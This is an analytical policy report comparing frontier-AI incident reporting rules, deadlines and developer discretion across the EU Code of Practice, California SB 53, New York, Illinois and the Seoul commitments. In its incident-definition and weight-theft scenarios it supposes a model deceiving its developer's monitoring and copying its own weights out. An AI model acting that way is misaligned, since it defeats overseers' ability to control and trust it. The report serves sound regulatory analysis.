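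If fraudsters used a model to run 1,000 unrelated scams that cost victims $2 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the threshold. It still would not count, because no single scam comes close to $1 billion and people were directing the model.

The Code covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation where the effects would be significant, without setting a minimum number of casualties or dollar amount of damage. This coverage is much wider, but it leaves more room to argue about whether a particular risk is large enough.

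It would be easy to assume that a company in California has to report an incident only after it has hurt more than 50 people. In fact that figure applies to just one of the four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as defined above, materialises and causes harm.
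- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A single broken arm would meet the harm threshold in the state laws' loss-of-control item. The state laws could be stricter here than the European ones, which count harm to a person's health only if it is serious.

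The European definition of a serious incident is wider in most other respects. CSIS lists death or serious harm to a person, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If a model's medical advice killed a user, the developer would probably have to report the death in Europe but probably not in California, because one death from bad advice is neither a catastrophe under the statute nor a loss of control.

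### Reporting deadlines

| Text | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| The Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
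| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that one has occurred |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from having facts to support a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| All three states | Critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

Section 15(c) of the Illinois act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, so the 15 days listed in CSIS's comparison is wrong.

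CSIS also concludes that developers have longer to report incidents in Europe than under most of the American bills. This is true of New York and Illinois for most incidents, but the Code's longest deadline is no longer than California's usual one. If a model shut down a power grid, the Code would require a report within two days, which is shorter than even the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois. If lives were in immediate danger, however, all three states would require a report sooner than the Code.

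When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. For example, a developer might find logs on 1 March that strongly suggest it lost control of a model and that someone was injured, then confirm this on 20 March. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due on 4 March because the logs already support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. California's SB 53 does not define "discovering" an incident, so the report there would be due on 16 March if discovery means finding the logs, or on 4 April if it means confirming what happened.

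New York's governor and legislative leaders negotiated over the reporting deadline and what would trigger a report. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed California's 15-day deadline and would have required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislative leaders secured a shorter deadline and a reasonable-belief standard instead. The New York State Senate's announcement of the deal, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, presents both as protections that go beyond California's.

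These deadlines apply only to the first report. Under the Code, a signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving it. In California and Illinois, the developer may amend its first report if it learns more, but does not have to. That first report can be brief. In Illinois, it must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short description.

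### Stolen weights with nobody hurt

Suppose criminals break into a developer's systems and copy the weights of its most capable model. The weights are the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, so the thieves can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer discovers the theft on a Monday, and nobody has been hurt. The company has signed the Code, sells the model in Europe and counts as a large frontier developer under all three state laws, which are in effect.

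Under the Code, the developer has until Saturday to report the theft to the AI Office, but California, New York and Illinois don't require it to report the theft at all. All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The other three kinds of incident in the definition don't apply either, because no catastrophe has occurred and the model has not injured anyone or deceived its developer.

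New York's shorter deadline and reasonable-belief standard make no difference here, because the developer knows that thieves took the weights but has no reason to believe that anyone has been injured. The 24-hour rule would not apply even if the thieves announced that they would use the model to attack a hospital the next day, because that rule covers imminent danger from a critical safety incident, and the theft is not yet one.

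Small changes to the facts alter the result:

| What happens | The Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal the weights and nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
| Criminals steal the weights and use the model in an attack that injures someone | 5 days for the theft | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| The model deceives its developer's monitoring and copies its own weights out, and nobody is hurt | 5 days | 15 days, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition |

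In the basic case, the theft of the weights would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even if the weights were worth more than $1 billion. The law counts intangible property, but it also requires the model to do something on the statutory list, and in this case people carried out the theft. A fall in the company's share price would not count as damage to property.

SB 53 has a second definition of "critical safety incident", which is easy to mistake for the one that governs company reports. This definition is in the Labor Code's whistleblower protections and includes thefts of weights that lead to property damage. It does not widen the developer's duty to report. However, the whistleblower rules protect an employee responsible for managing these risks who tells the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public. The state might therefore learn of such a theft from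 an employee even though the company had no duty to report it.

It is less clear whether a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must report a theft of its model weights. CSIS includes serious cybersecurity breaches in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, but that category comes from the Code. The Act's own definition requires an event to lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms, so Meta could argue that a theft has not yet led to any of them. The AI Office might reply that losing the weights is itself serious harm to property, or that Meta needs some equivalent to the Code's five-day rule to show that it complies with the Act.

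### Testing incident rules on real events

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that rules requiring confirmed harm are a general weakness of SB 53 and the AI Act. They drew up eight criteria for when an AI incident should lead to an international response, based on the two laws, the Code and the incident rules of fields such as aviation, nuclear safety and finance. They then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. Five warranted international escalation, two warranted a lower-level alert and three warranted no action.

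Gomez and colleagues object to waiting for harm because the developer often cannot see it. A company may know that someone has stolen its weights, but not what the thieves do with them. A hospital or police force may see the injuries without knowing that a stolen model played a part. Gomez and colleagues would therefore require immediate escalation in certain cases, even if no one has been hurt. These include the theft of weights from a model that could significantly help people cause harm, expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, and a model that has evaded its developer's control.

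This criticism applies to most of SB 53's definition, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the clause on deceptive models can make an event reportable before it causes harm. Gomez and colleagues also cite the Labor Code as the source of the reporting duty, although the definition there is for whistleblowers. Their main point still holds, because under both definitions a theft of weights counts only if some harm results.

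They also found that neither law provides a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. One of their test cases was the use of xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of people, including minors, without their consent. Thousands of users, acting separately, produced about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. Under the researchers' criteria, these images formed one pattern that should be escalated. A rule applied to each image separately could miss the scale of the harm.

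Sometimes there is no separate incident to report. OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues suggest basing thresholds for such cases on how common a problem becomes, such as a sudden rise above its normal level. But developers hold most of the data needed to establish what is normal, so a regulator would have to get it from them before enforcing such a rule.

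Another criticism, specific to the European rules, concerns how the AI Act defines a serious incident. The definition includes infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and a company's staff may struggle to identify these within days. California's casualty and damage thresholds are much narrower, but they are easier to apply once the facts are known. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable signs of each legal category before an incident happens.

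The study covers only ten incidents, which cannot represent every kind of AI risk, and other researchers might have classified some of them differently. The study's threshold is also for involving other countries, which is a higher bar than for telling a national regulator. For example, security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes. Gomez and colleagues called this a strong near miss that warranted only an alert, but a national regulator might reasonably want a full report. The assessment dates from April 2026, before Illinois passed its law, but its criticism of confirmed-harm rules also applies to Illinois because the state uses California's definition of an incident.

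A comparison can show this problem by giving near misses a separate entry. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a scoring scheme for AI governance, has one criterion for whether formal rules require incident reports and another for whether reporting explicitly covers near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks. Two criteria are better than a single mark for incident reporting, but they can still mislead. California might get credit on both because of its clause on deceptive models, even though a developer there can have its model weights stolen without having to report the theft. A crosswalk would show this gap if it recorded, for each kind of incident, whether someone has to be hurt before the reporting duty applies.

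## Measuring how much discretion a requirement leaves

Many rows of a crosswalk contain no numbers. For example, the Code requires "appropriate" safety mitigations, and SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" cybersecurity. To compare such duties, whoever compiles the crosswalk has to work out how much discretion each one leaves, meaning the range of choices a developer can make and still comply. Lawyers and political scientists have studied discretion for decades, but mostly in courts and government agencies, so their methods need some adapting for AI companies.

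### Rules, standards and delegation

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by whether the law's requirements are settled before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because lawmakers decide in advance what is too fast, whereas a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards. Rules cost more to write, while standards cost more to follow and enforce. Kaplow concluded that rules suit conduct that happens often, because the cost of writing them is spread over many cases.

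Few companies develop frontier AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under it, according to an accompanying statement by the experts who led the drafting. Kaplow's argument therefore favours standards here, though less strongly as each company releases more models.

Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) assesses a rule by whether its words have a settled meaning, whether people can apply it without much effort, and whether it covers the conduct it is meant to cover. A ban on piloting commercial aircraft after turning 60 is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds healthy pilots and lets unfit younger ones fly. A ban on piloting by anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident fits the purpose better but is much harder to apply. Like the age limit, the compute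 thresholds in AI laws are precise but can miss a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

*The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues, rates international agreements on obligation (how firmly they bind the parties), precision (how clearly they define the required conduct) and delegation (how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply them). These can vary separately. Article 55 of the AI Act is binding but imprecise, and it leaves a lot of interpretation to the AI Office. The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model is clearer about what a company must do, but it is voluntary and nobody has authority to interpret it.

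Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, turned discretion into a number. They studied 257 major American laws passed between 1947 and 1992 to find out how much choice Congress had given the executive branch. For each law, they calculated *r*, the share of its main provisions that delegated discretionary authority. They then looked for 14 kinds of constraint, such as deadlines, reporting requirements and public hearings, and calculated *c*, the share of the 14 that the law contained. The formula for discretion, *d*, reduces the delegated share in proportion to the constraints:

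*d* = *r* − (*r* × *c*)

If a law has 40 provisions and 10 of them delegate authority, *r* is 25 percent. If it contains 7 of the 14 constraints, *c* is 50 percent, so *d* is 12.5 percent.

Summaries sometimes shorten the formula to *d* = *r* − *c*, which is wrong if read as plain subtraction. In Epstein and O'Halloran's study, *r* averaged 28.4 percent and *c* averaged 31.0 percent, so subtraction would give a negative average discretion, but they report an average of 18.3 percent.

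The formula can't be applied to AI companies without changes. It gives every provision equal weight, and it measures the freedom of government agencies, which do not profit from a weak reading of the law as a developer might. Epstein and O'Halloran also acknowledge that coding the laws took individual judgement, which they tried to limit with written rules. But their basic approach of counting the choices a text leaves to the recipient, then deducting from that count if somebody can check how the recipient uses them, is still useful.

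*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the debate over rules and standards to frontier AI. It describes a spectrum from principles, such as a requirement that AI systems be safe and secure, to rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. It offers a framework for setting an upper limit on how specific each requirement should be and deciding who should specify it. The paper applies this framework to nine safety practices, including model evaluation and the security of model weights.

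They recommend that policymakers start mainly with high-level principles and write rules for any practice that is ready for them. Regulators and third parties should closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and governments should urgently build up their regulators' capacity. Requirements should probably become more specific over time. On this view, the right amount of discretion differs between the clauses of a single document, so a comparison has to measure discretion clause by clause.

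### Why counting words fails

The quickest way to estimate how much a text constrains people is to count its commands. RegData, a project begun at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, counts "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited" in American regulations. This method is reasonable for comparing thousands of pages that officials drafted in a similar style, but AI safety documents come from drafters with very different habits.

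The Code uses "will" to state duties, as in "Signatories will define a goal". Its safety chapter uses "shall" only in passages about interpretation. The Seoul commitments contain none of RegData's five terms, so they would score zero even though they include a promise to withhold dangerous models.

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) often uses "shall" for duties that don't fall on AI developers. The word appears eleven times in the section on developers' frameworks and transparency reports, and twelve times in a section on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. The CalCompute section requires nothing of AI developers. Even in the section for developers, one "shall" introduces the whole duty to write, follow and publish a safety framework, and another defines when a developer counts as having complied.

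The verb that follows "shall" matters more than "shall" itself. A word count treats a rule that a developer "shall encrypt" something the same as SB 53's formula, under which a developer shall publish a framework that "describes how" it approaches a topic. The SB 53 formula constrains the developer's security or testing much less than a rule to encrypt would.

ISO's drafting rules reserve "shall" for requirements and use "should" for recommendations, so counting "shall" makes some sense within an ISO standard. It doesn't work for comparing documents, because they may use these words differently. In the Seoul commitments, for example, "should" introduces details of what the companies have promised, such as the factors a risk assessment should consider.

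Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, faced the same problem when they built a system for turning rulebooks into tests of AI behaviour. AI companies write the specifications for their models almost entirely with "should", so a filter for obligatory verbs would have removed those documents. Rhodes and Singer therefore set the filter for each type of document before looking at the output. An expert then checked a sample and found that five of the ten passages phrased as descriptions still bound an AI system, while four of the fifteen phrased as obligations did not.

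In *Measuring discretion and delegation in legislative texts*, Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2021) used the grammatical structure of sentences to identify legally relevant provisions, the agents in them and the actions delegated to those agents. A method like this could separate CalCompute's duties from a developer's. It would still need to distinguish a requirement to describe a security practice from a requirement to meet a security standard.

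### Five decisions within a duty

A more reliable method takes one obligation at a time and asks who decides five things:

1. Does the duty apply to this model?
2. What does the developer have to do?
3. How good does the result have to be?
4. When does the developer have to do it?
5. Who judges whether the developer has complied?

The coder gives each decision one of three marks. "Fixed" means that the text settles the decision or assigns it to someone other than the developer. "Developer" means that the developer decides and nobody has clear authority to reject its choice. "Reviewable" means that the developer decides first, under a word such as "appropriate", but a regulator can reject the choice. A minimum level counts as fixed if a developer could fail to reach it, even if the developer may do more.

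The share of decisions left to the developer is the number marked "developer" divided by five. Decisions marked "reviewable" turn this share into a range. The low end applies if the regulator examines all of them, and the high end applies if it examines none. A duty with one decision marked "developer" and two marked "reviewable" has a range of 20 to 60 percent.

This simplifies what Epstein and O'Halloran did with constraints. It doesn't assign a numerical value to a power of review, because that value depends on how a regulator uses the power. The range shows how much the answer depends on that use.

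The five questions should be about the safety measure, not the document that describes it. SB 53 specifies who must write a framework, where to publish it and which ten topics to cover, so a coder who scored the duty to write a framework would find very little discretion. But that score wouldn't show whether a company has to secure its models. To find that out, the coder would need to ask about security, where SB 53 largely lets the company write its own requirement.

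### Treating qualifiers separately

Words such as "appropriate" and "necessary" can give a developer discretion, but how much depends on where they appear, whether the text defines them and who can reject the developer's interpretation. It helps to record these details for every qualifier before marking the five decisions.

| Wording | Decision it affects | Definition or test | Who can reject the developer's view |
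|---|---|---|---|
| The Code: "appropriate" safety mitigations | How good | Suitable and necessary for reducing systemic risk | AI Office |
| The Code: publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary" | Whether the duty applies | Necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | AI Office |
| SB 53: update the framework "as appropriate" | Whether the duty applies | None | Nobody clearly |
| Seoul commitments: consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Whether the duty applies | None | Nobody |

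The European Commission's glossary defines "appropriate" by purpose, so a safeguard that doesn't reduce the risk is not appropriate, even if the developer thinks it is. The recitals add that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, which the glossary places beyond accepted best practice. If one company invents a much better way to test for dangerous capabilities, its competitors may have to catch up, so a "state of the art" requirement can limit a developer's choices even though the phrase is vague.

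SB 53 does not define "as appropriate". Its penalty section covers a developer that fails to publish a compliant document or breaks its own framework, but does not mention one that reviews its framework and wrongly decides to leave it unchanged. The Attorney General might argue that an outdated framework is not a compliant document, but that is a much weaker basis for review than the AI Office has.

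The Code gives the AI Office several ways to challenge a developer's interpretation. Its objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. A recital also requires readers to interpret every measure in light of the goal of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which makes it harder to exploit loopholes in the wording. Developers must keep records of their key decisions and why they chose a particular method, and show them to the Office on request.

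Another recital helps developers by making scrutiny proportionate to the risk, so a company can argue that a less dangerous model needs less testing. The AI Office can reject that argument too, but it would need the technical knowledge to explain why.

### Stopping when the risk is unacceptable

The three worked comparisons concern a developer that has signed the Code and the Seoul commitments and counts as a large frontier developer in California. In the first, the developer has finished a new model and is deciding whether to release it.

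| Decision | The Code | SB 53 | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the duty applies | Fixed | Developer | Fixed |
| What to do | Fixed | Developer | Fixed |
| How safe is safe enough | Reviewable | Developer | Developer |
| When | Fixed | Developer | Fixed |
| Who judges | Fixed | Fixed | Developer |
| **Share left to the developer** | **0–20%** | **80%** | **40%** |

The Code allows a release only if the risks are acceptable, and the signatory chooses the criteria for this within limits. For the main categories of risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must also add a safety margin for problems such as tests that underestimate the model or safeguards that users get around. The signatory must give the AI Office a detailed justification by the time the model goes on the market, but it does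 not have to wait for the Office's approval, so a review may come after release.

SB 53 leaves the release decision to the developer and doesn't require the developer's framework to include any condition for withholding a model. If the framework does include one, the Attorney General can sue the developer for breaking it, and a court decides the case. The last decision therefore counts as fixed, even though the developer chose the condition the court would enforce.

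The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets each company set the thresholds that would stop a release, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". The company has to explain how it chose the thresholds, and it assesses for itself whether the model stays below them. It may also change its approach if it explains the changes publicly.

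SB 53 and the Seoul commitments differ in the table because Seoul signatories have promised that crossing their thresholds will have a consequence. But the 40 percent figure probably makes the Seoul promise look stricter than it is, because a company that both sets the acceptable level of risk and judges whether it has met it controls the two most important decisions. Anyone who publishes the shares should publish the five marks beside them.

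### Outside evaluation of models

Here the question is whether people outside the company must test the new model for dangerous capabilities before its release.

| Decision | The Code | SB 53 | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the duty applies | Reviewable | Developer | Fixed |
| What to do | Fixed | Developer | Fixed |
| How good the evaluation must be | Reviewable | Developer | Developer |
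| When | Fixed | Developer | Developer |
| Who judges | Fixed | Fixed | Developer |
| **Share left to the developer** | **0–40%** | **80%** | **60%** |

The Code requires independent outside evaluators to test the model as part of the full risk assessment before release, with two exceptions. One allows a developer to skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing model that meets certain conditions. To use this exception, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, find that any increase in scores on relevant benchmarks is negligible or minor, and know of no other reason to expect a material increase in risk. It must also explain to the AI Office why the comparison is justified.

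The other exception applies if the developer searched early and still failed to appoint qualified evaluators. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A developer that uses this exception has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A developer could abuse the exception by offering terms that few evaluators would accept, so whether the duty applies depends partly on how closely the AI Office examines the search.

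"Adequately qualified" evaluators need significant expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and suitable information security. The Code also requires that evaluators be given adequate access, computing power and time, normally at least 20 business days. Access can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because an evaluator who tests only the public version may see refusals and learn little about what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

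Under a separate duty, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The developer may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain conditions, and its disclosure policy normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. This duty belongs in its own row of a crosswalk because it has a different trigger, and combining the two duties would make it unclear which one a developer had met.

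SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties and, when it releases a model, to summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer could truthfully say that none were. It would have to keep any promise of outside testing in its framework, but the statute doesn't require it to make one.

The Seoul result depends on which part of the document the coder reads. The first numbered commitment says only that risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". On that wording alone, the developer would control all five decisions. However, the opening section commits the companies to internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats. Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave dangerously to find its weaknesses. This commitment settles two of the five decisions, whether outsiders take part and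 what they do, so the developer's share falls to 60 percent. The developer still decides how skilled the outsiders must be, how long they get and whether they must finish before release.

### Security of model weights

The last comparison concerns the protection of the model's weights from theft before release.

| Decision | The Code | SB 53 | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the duty applies | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
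| What to do | Reviewable | Developer | Developer |
| How strong the protection must be | Fixed | Developer | Developer |
| When | Reviewable | Developer | Developer |
| Who judges | Fixed | Fixed | Developer |
| **Share left to the developer** | **0–40%** | **60%** | **80%** |

The Code is most specific about how strong the protection must be. A developer's security goal must cover non-state groups that the glossary describes as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation. These groups start with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders and any other attackers the developer expects. The developer therefore has some discretion over whether to prepare for hostile governments, but must always prepare for these groups and insiders.

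An appendix lists security measures, including multi-factor authentication, a registry of every device that stores weights, strong encryption, and background checks on staff who could gain access. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office. The developer may also phase in the measures "appropriately" as the model becomes more capable. None of the commitment applies to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

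SB 53 requires the framework to cover "cybersecurity practices" that protect unreleased weights from internal and external parties. The table marks the existence of a duty as fixed because a developer can hardly describe practices it doesn't have. A stricter coder might mark it as the developer's choice, which would raise SB 53 to 80 percent, the same as the Seoul commitments. Either way, the law does not specify how capable an attacker the developer must stop.

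The Seoul signatories promise to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, and they mention "robust" controls for unreleased weights. They choose the controls, decide what is robust and judge the result. SB 53 leaves more discretion than the Seoul commitments on stopping and outside evaluation but less on security, a difference that averaging the three duties would hide.

### When vague duties are strict and precise ones are trivial

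A duty can have a low share and still be easy to meet. SB 53 requires a report on a new model to include its release date and the languages it supports. The Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Both leave the developer almost no choice, but they would delay a release by a few minutes at most. A comparison therefore needs to include both the share and a description of what the duty would change.

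Vague wording can also be very strict. New York's abandoned ban on releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" didn't specify which risks were unreasonable, but a developer could not have relied on its own definition, because a court could have rejected it. The five-decision method gives this ban a range of 0 to 20 percent, the same as the Code's rule on stopping, whereas a measure of precision alone would have rated it as lax.

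A developer that can't predict how a court will interpret a vague rule may be more cautious than the regulator intended, while one that expects weak enforcement may be less cautious. The same words can therefore constrain two companies differently, and a score based on the text cannot measure the difference.

For the Code, much depends on whether the AI Office has enough staff to use its powers. The experts who led the drafting supported expanding the Office's safety unit to 100 people and the full team implementing the AI Act to 200. They also warned that nobody at the Office was assigned to track developments in frontier AI, because its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines.

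The high end of each range already assumes that the Office accepts every reviewable choice. Even then, the Code leaves less discretion than SB 53 or the Seoul commitments on all three duties. But the high end still assumes that the Office judges whether developers meet the fixed parts. If it did not do even that, the "who judges" decision would pass to the developer as well:

| Duty | The Code with full review | The Code with no review of qualifiers | The Code with no oversight at all | Seoul commitments |
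|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Outside evaluation | 0% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Weight security | 0% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

On stopping and outside evaluation, the Code without oversight would leave developers as much discretion as the Seoul commitments do. It would still leave them less discretion on security because it specifies which attackers they must be able to resist. That requirement is defined in the text and doesn't need a regulator to settle it, although the text alone can't make developers comply.

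### The case for leaving discretion

Schuett and colleagues favour principles at first because they think AI risks are poorly understood and changing fast, many safety practices are immature, and developers are best placed to improve those practices. A detailed testing protocol could quickly become outdated, yet companies would still have to follow it. They might also concentrate on completing every step in the protocol and ignore a new danger it didn't mention.

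Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators will have limited expertise and information, but will be better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They further assume that frontier developers can cope with some legal uncertainty, which is plausible for the largest companies but less so for a start-up with no legal department. They accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong.

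The strongest reply to Schuett and colleagues starts from another of their own assumptions, that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. The company that knows the most about a model also has the most to gain from a generous view of what is safe, and it may persuade a regulator that lacks expertise to accept that view. Detailed rules would be easier to enforce, even if they were imperfect. Schuett and colleagues propose close oversight to address this, so their argument supports giving developers discretion only if somebody can challenge how they use it.

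That condition fits the Code much better than SB 53. The Code lets developers choose many of their methods but gives the AI Office the information and authority to question those choices. SB 53 also leaves developers free to choose, but it has no standard by which the Attorney General could reject a published framework just for having safety thresholds that are too weak. Someone could still defend SB 53 on the separate ground that disclosure is a sensible first step.

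Regular revision could also reduce the risk of outdated rules. The experts behind the Code recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. This would help where researchers have already found a better method than the one in the text, but not where nobody yet knows how to measure a risk well, as with some ways people could lose control of a model.

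How much discretion a clause leaves should therefore depend on how well people understand its subject. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes the Code as turning the AI Act's general requirements into concrete standards. This description fits the Code's security measures, many of which are established practice in other industries. It fits the rule on stopping less well, because the Code specifies how to reach a decision but not how much risk is acceptable. Letting developers choose their methods is easier to defend than letting them choose the acceptable level of risk, because the public bears much of the harm if that level is too high.

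### How many clauses can become tests of a model

For some requirements, giving the model a task and seeing whether it complies is a more direct check than reading the text. BMMS, a system built by Rhodes and Singer, runs this check for any published policy. They extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including two AI companies' specifications for their models, financial regulations and three laws on AI transparency. They counted an obligation as testable if an AI assistant could obey or break it in a single response or tool call.

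Three AI models from different companies voted on each obligation, and a majority found 489 of them testable, or 48.8 percent. The share varied widely by type of document:

| Type of document | Obligations | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' specifications for their models | 572 | 68.0% |
| AI transparency laws | 62 | 32.3% |
| Financial conduct regulation | 181 | 25.4% |
| Analytical guidance | 163 | 16.0% |

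The remaining 25 obligations came from an acceptable-use policy, for which the paper gives no separate rate.

Rhodes and Singer attribute the gap to a difference in who has to act. Company specifications set out how a model should behave, while regulation usually places duties on a firm, even when the aim is to change the model's output to users. For example, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Rhodes and Singer had predicted that 60 to 90 percent of the article's obligations would be testable, but 39.3 percent were, because many were duties to design the system in a certain way.

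The figures for laws are the least certain. One expert checked 60 obligations without knowing how the AI models had voted. Of the 18 obligations from company specifications that the models had found testable, the expert agreed on 17. The sample included only two such obligations from transparency laws and the acceptable-use policy combined, and the expert rejected both. Two cases are too few to correct the 32.3 percent figure, but they give little reason to trust it. The expert also thought the models had wrongly excluded 10 of another 18 company-specification obligations, so the gap between specifications and regulation may be wider than the table shows.

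Extraction also often kept an obligation but dropped its qualifiers. In one case, the original let a model break a prohibition if obeying it would enable a more severe harm, but the extracted version left out this exception, so a model that correctly used it would fail the test. Losing a qualifier makes a requirement look stricter than it is, so anyone who uses AI to split laws into obligations should check for missing qualifiers.

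The study did not include the Code, SB 53 or the Seoul commitments. Most of their duties would probably not count as testable by its criteria, however precise they are, because they concern what a company does. A 72-hour reporting deadline, for example, leaves almost no discretion, but prompting a model can't show whether its developer met the deadline. It also can't show whether the developer hired independent evaluators, protected the weights or would have cancelled the release if the risks had been too high. Checking those duties requires access to the company's records and staff.

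## Requirements whose content the company writes itself

Suppose two large developers each release a new model without letting outsiders test it. The first developer's safety framework said that outside experts would test every new model, while the second's said that the company would decide case by case. Under California's SB 53, only the first developer has broken the law.

SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover, leaves the developer to fill in the content, and then requires the developer to follow what it wrote. The requirements therefore vary from company to company, and someone who reads only the statute will miss most of them. The New York and Illinois laws work the same way and raise the same problem.

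### What SB 53 fixes and what it leaves blank

Under the statute's text in AGORA, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten things:

- using national and international standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- applying safeguards
- reviewing those safeguards before a release or extensive internal use
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased weights
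- responding to incidents
- making sure its own staff carry all this out
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the law specifies no standards or methods for any of these. According to the California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

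The statute requires the framework to describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards. Singer and Phillips-Robins slightly overstate this duty when they write that the framework must explain why the company believes its safeguards are adequate. A company could probably comply by describing who carries out the review and when, without defending the result.

The law limits what the developer can write, however. It defines which risks count as catastrophic, so a developer can't comply with a framework that covers only milder risks. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that described a security team it didn't have would break this rule. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the published version, but they must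 describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

A large developer can also set the schedule for one duty outside the framework. It must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it communicates in writing. A crosswalk that lists this duty as quarterly would be wrong for a developer that has chosen a longer interval.

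### How the Code limits what a company can write

A signatory to the Code also writes its own framework, but the Code specifies part of the content. A Future of Life Institute table compares the Code's measures with the documents of eight AI companies. According to its summary, the Code's rule on acceptable risk covers decisions to develop and use a model as well as to release it. Signatories must assign responsibility for owning, monitoring and overseeing systemic risks, provide enough money, staff and computing power to the people responsible, and have a board committee or another suitable independent body oversee the process. They must also keep records of key decisions for at least ten years.

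A company can therefore breach the Code by writing a thin framework, even if it follows that framework perfectly. The AI Office receives the framework and can check it against these minimums. In California anyone can read the framework, but the law sets no minimum level of safety to check it against.

Researchers can score the frameworks companies write under California's law because the law makes companies publish them, apart from redactions. They often can't do the same for the Code because a signatory may publish only a summary, or nothing at all. Researchers might therefore have to compare the Code's minimum requirements with the documents companies wrote for California. They should label the two clearly, since companies' European frameworks may go well beyond the minimum.

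### Scoring the floor, the current level and the ease of weakening

A law of this kind needs three separate measurements. The floor is the least a company could write and still comply. The current level is what companies have written. The ease of weakening is how quickly, and with how little effort, a company could move from its current level towards the floor.

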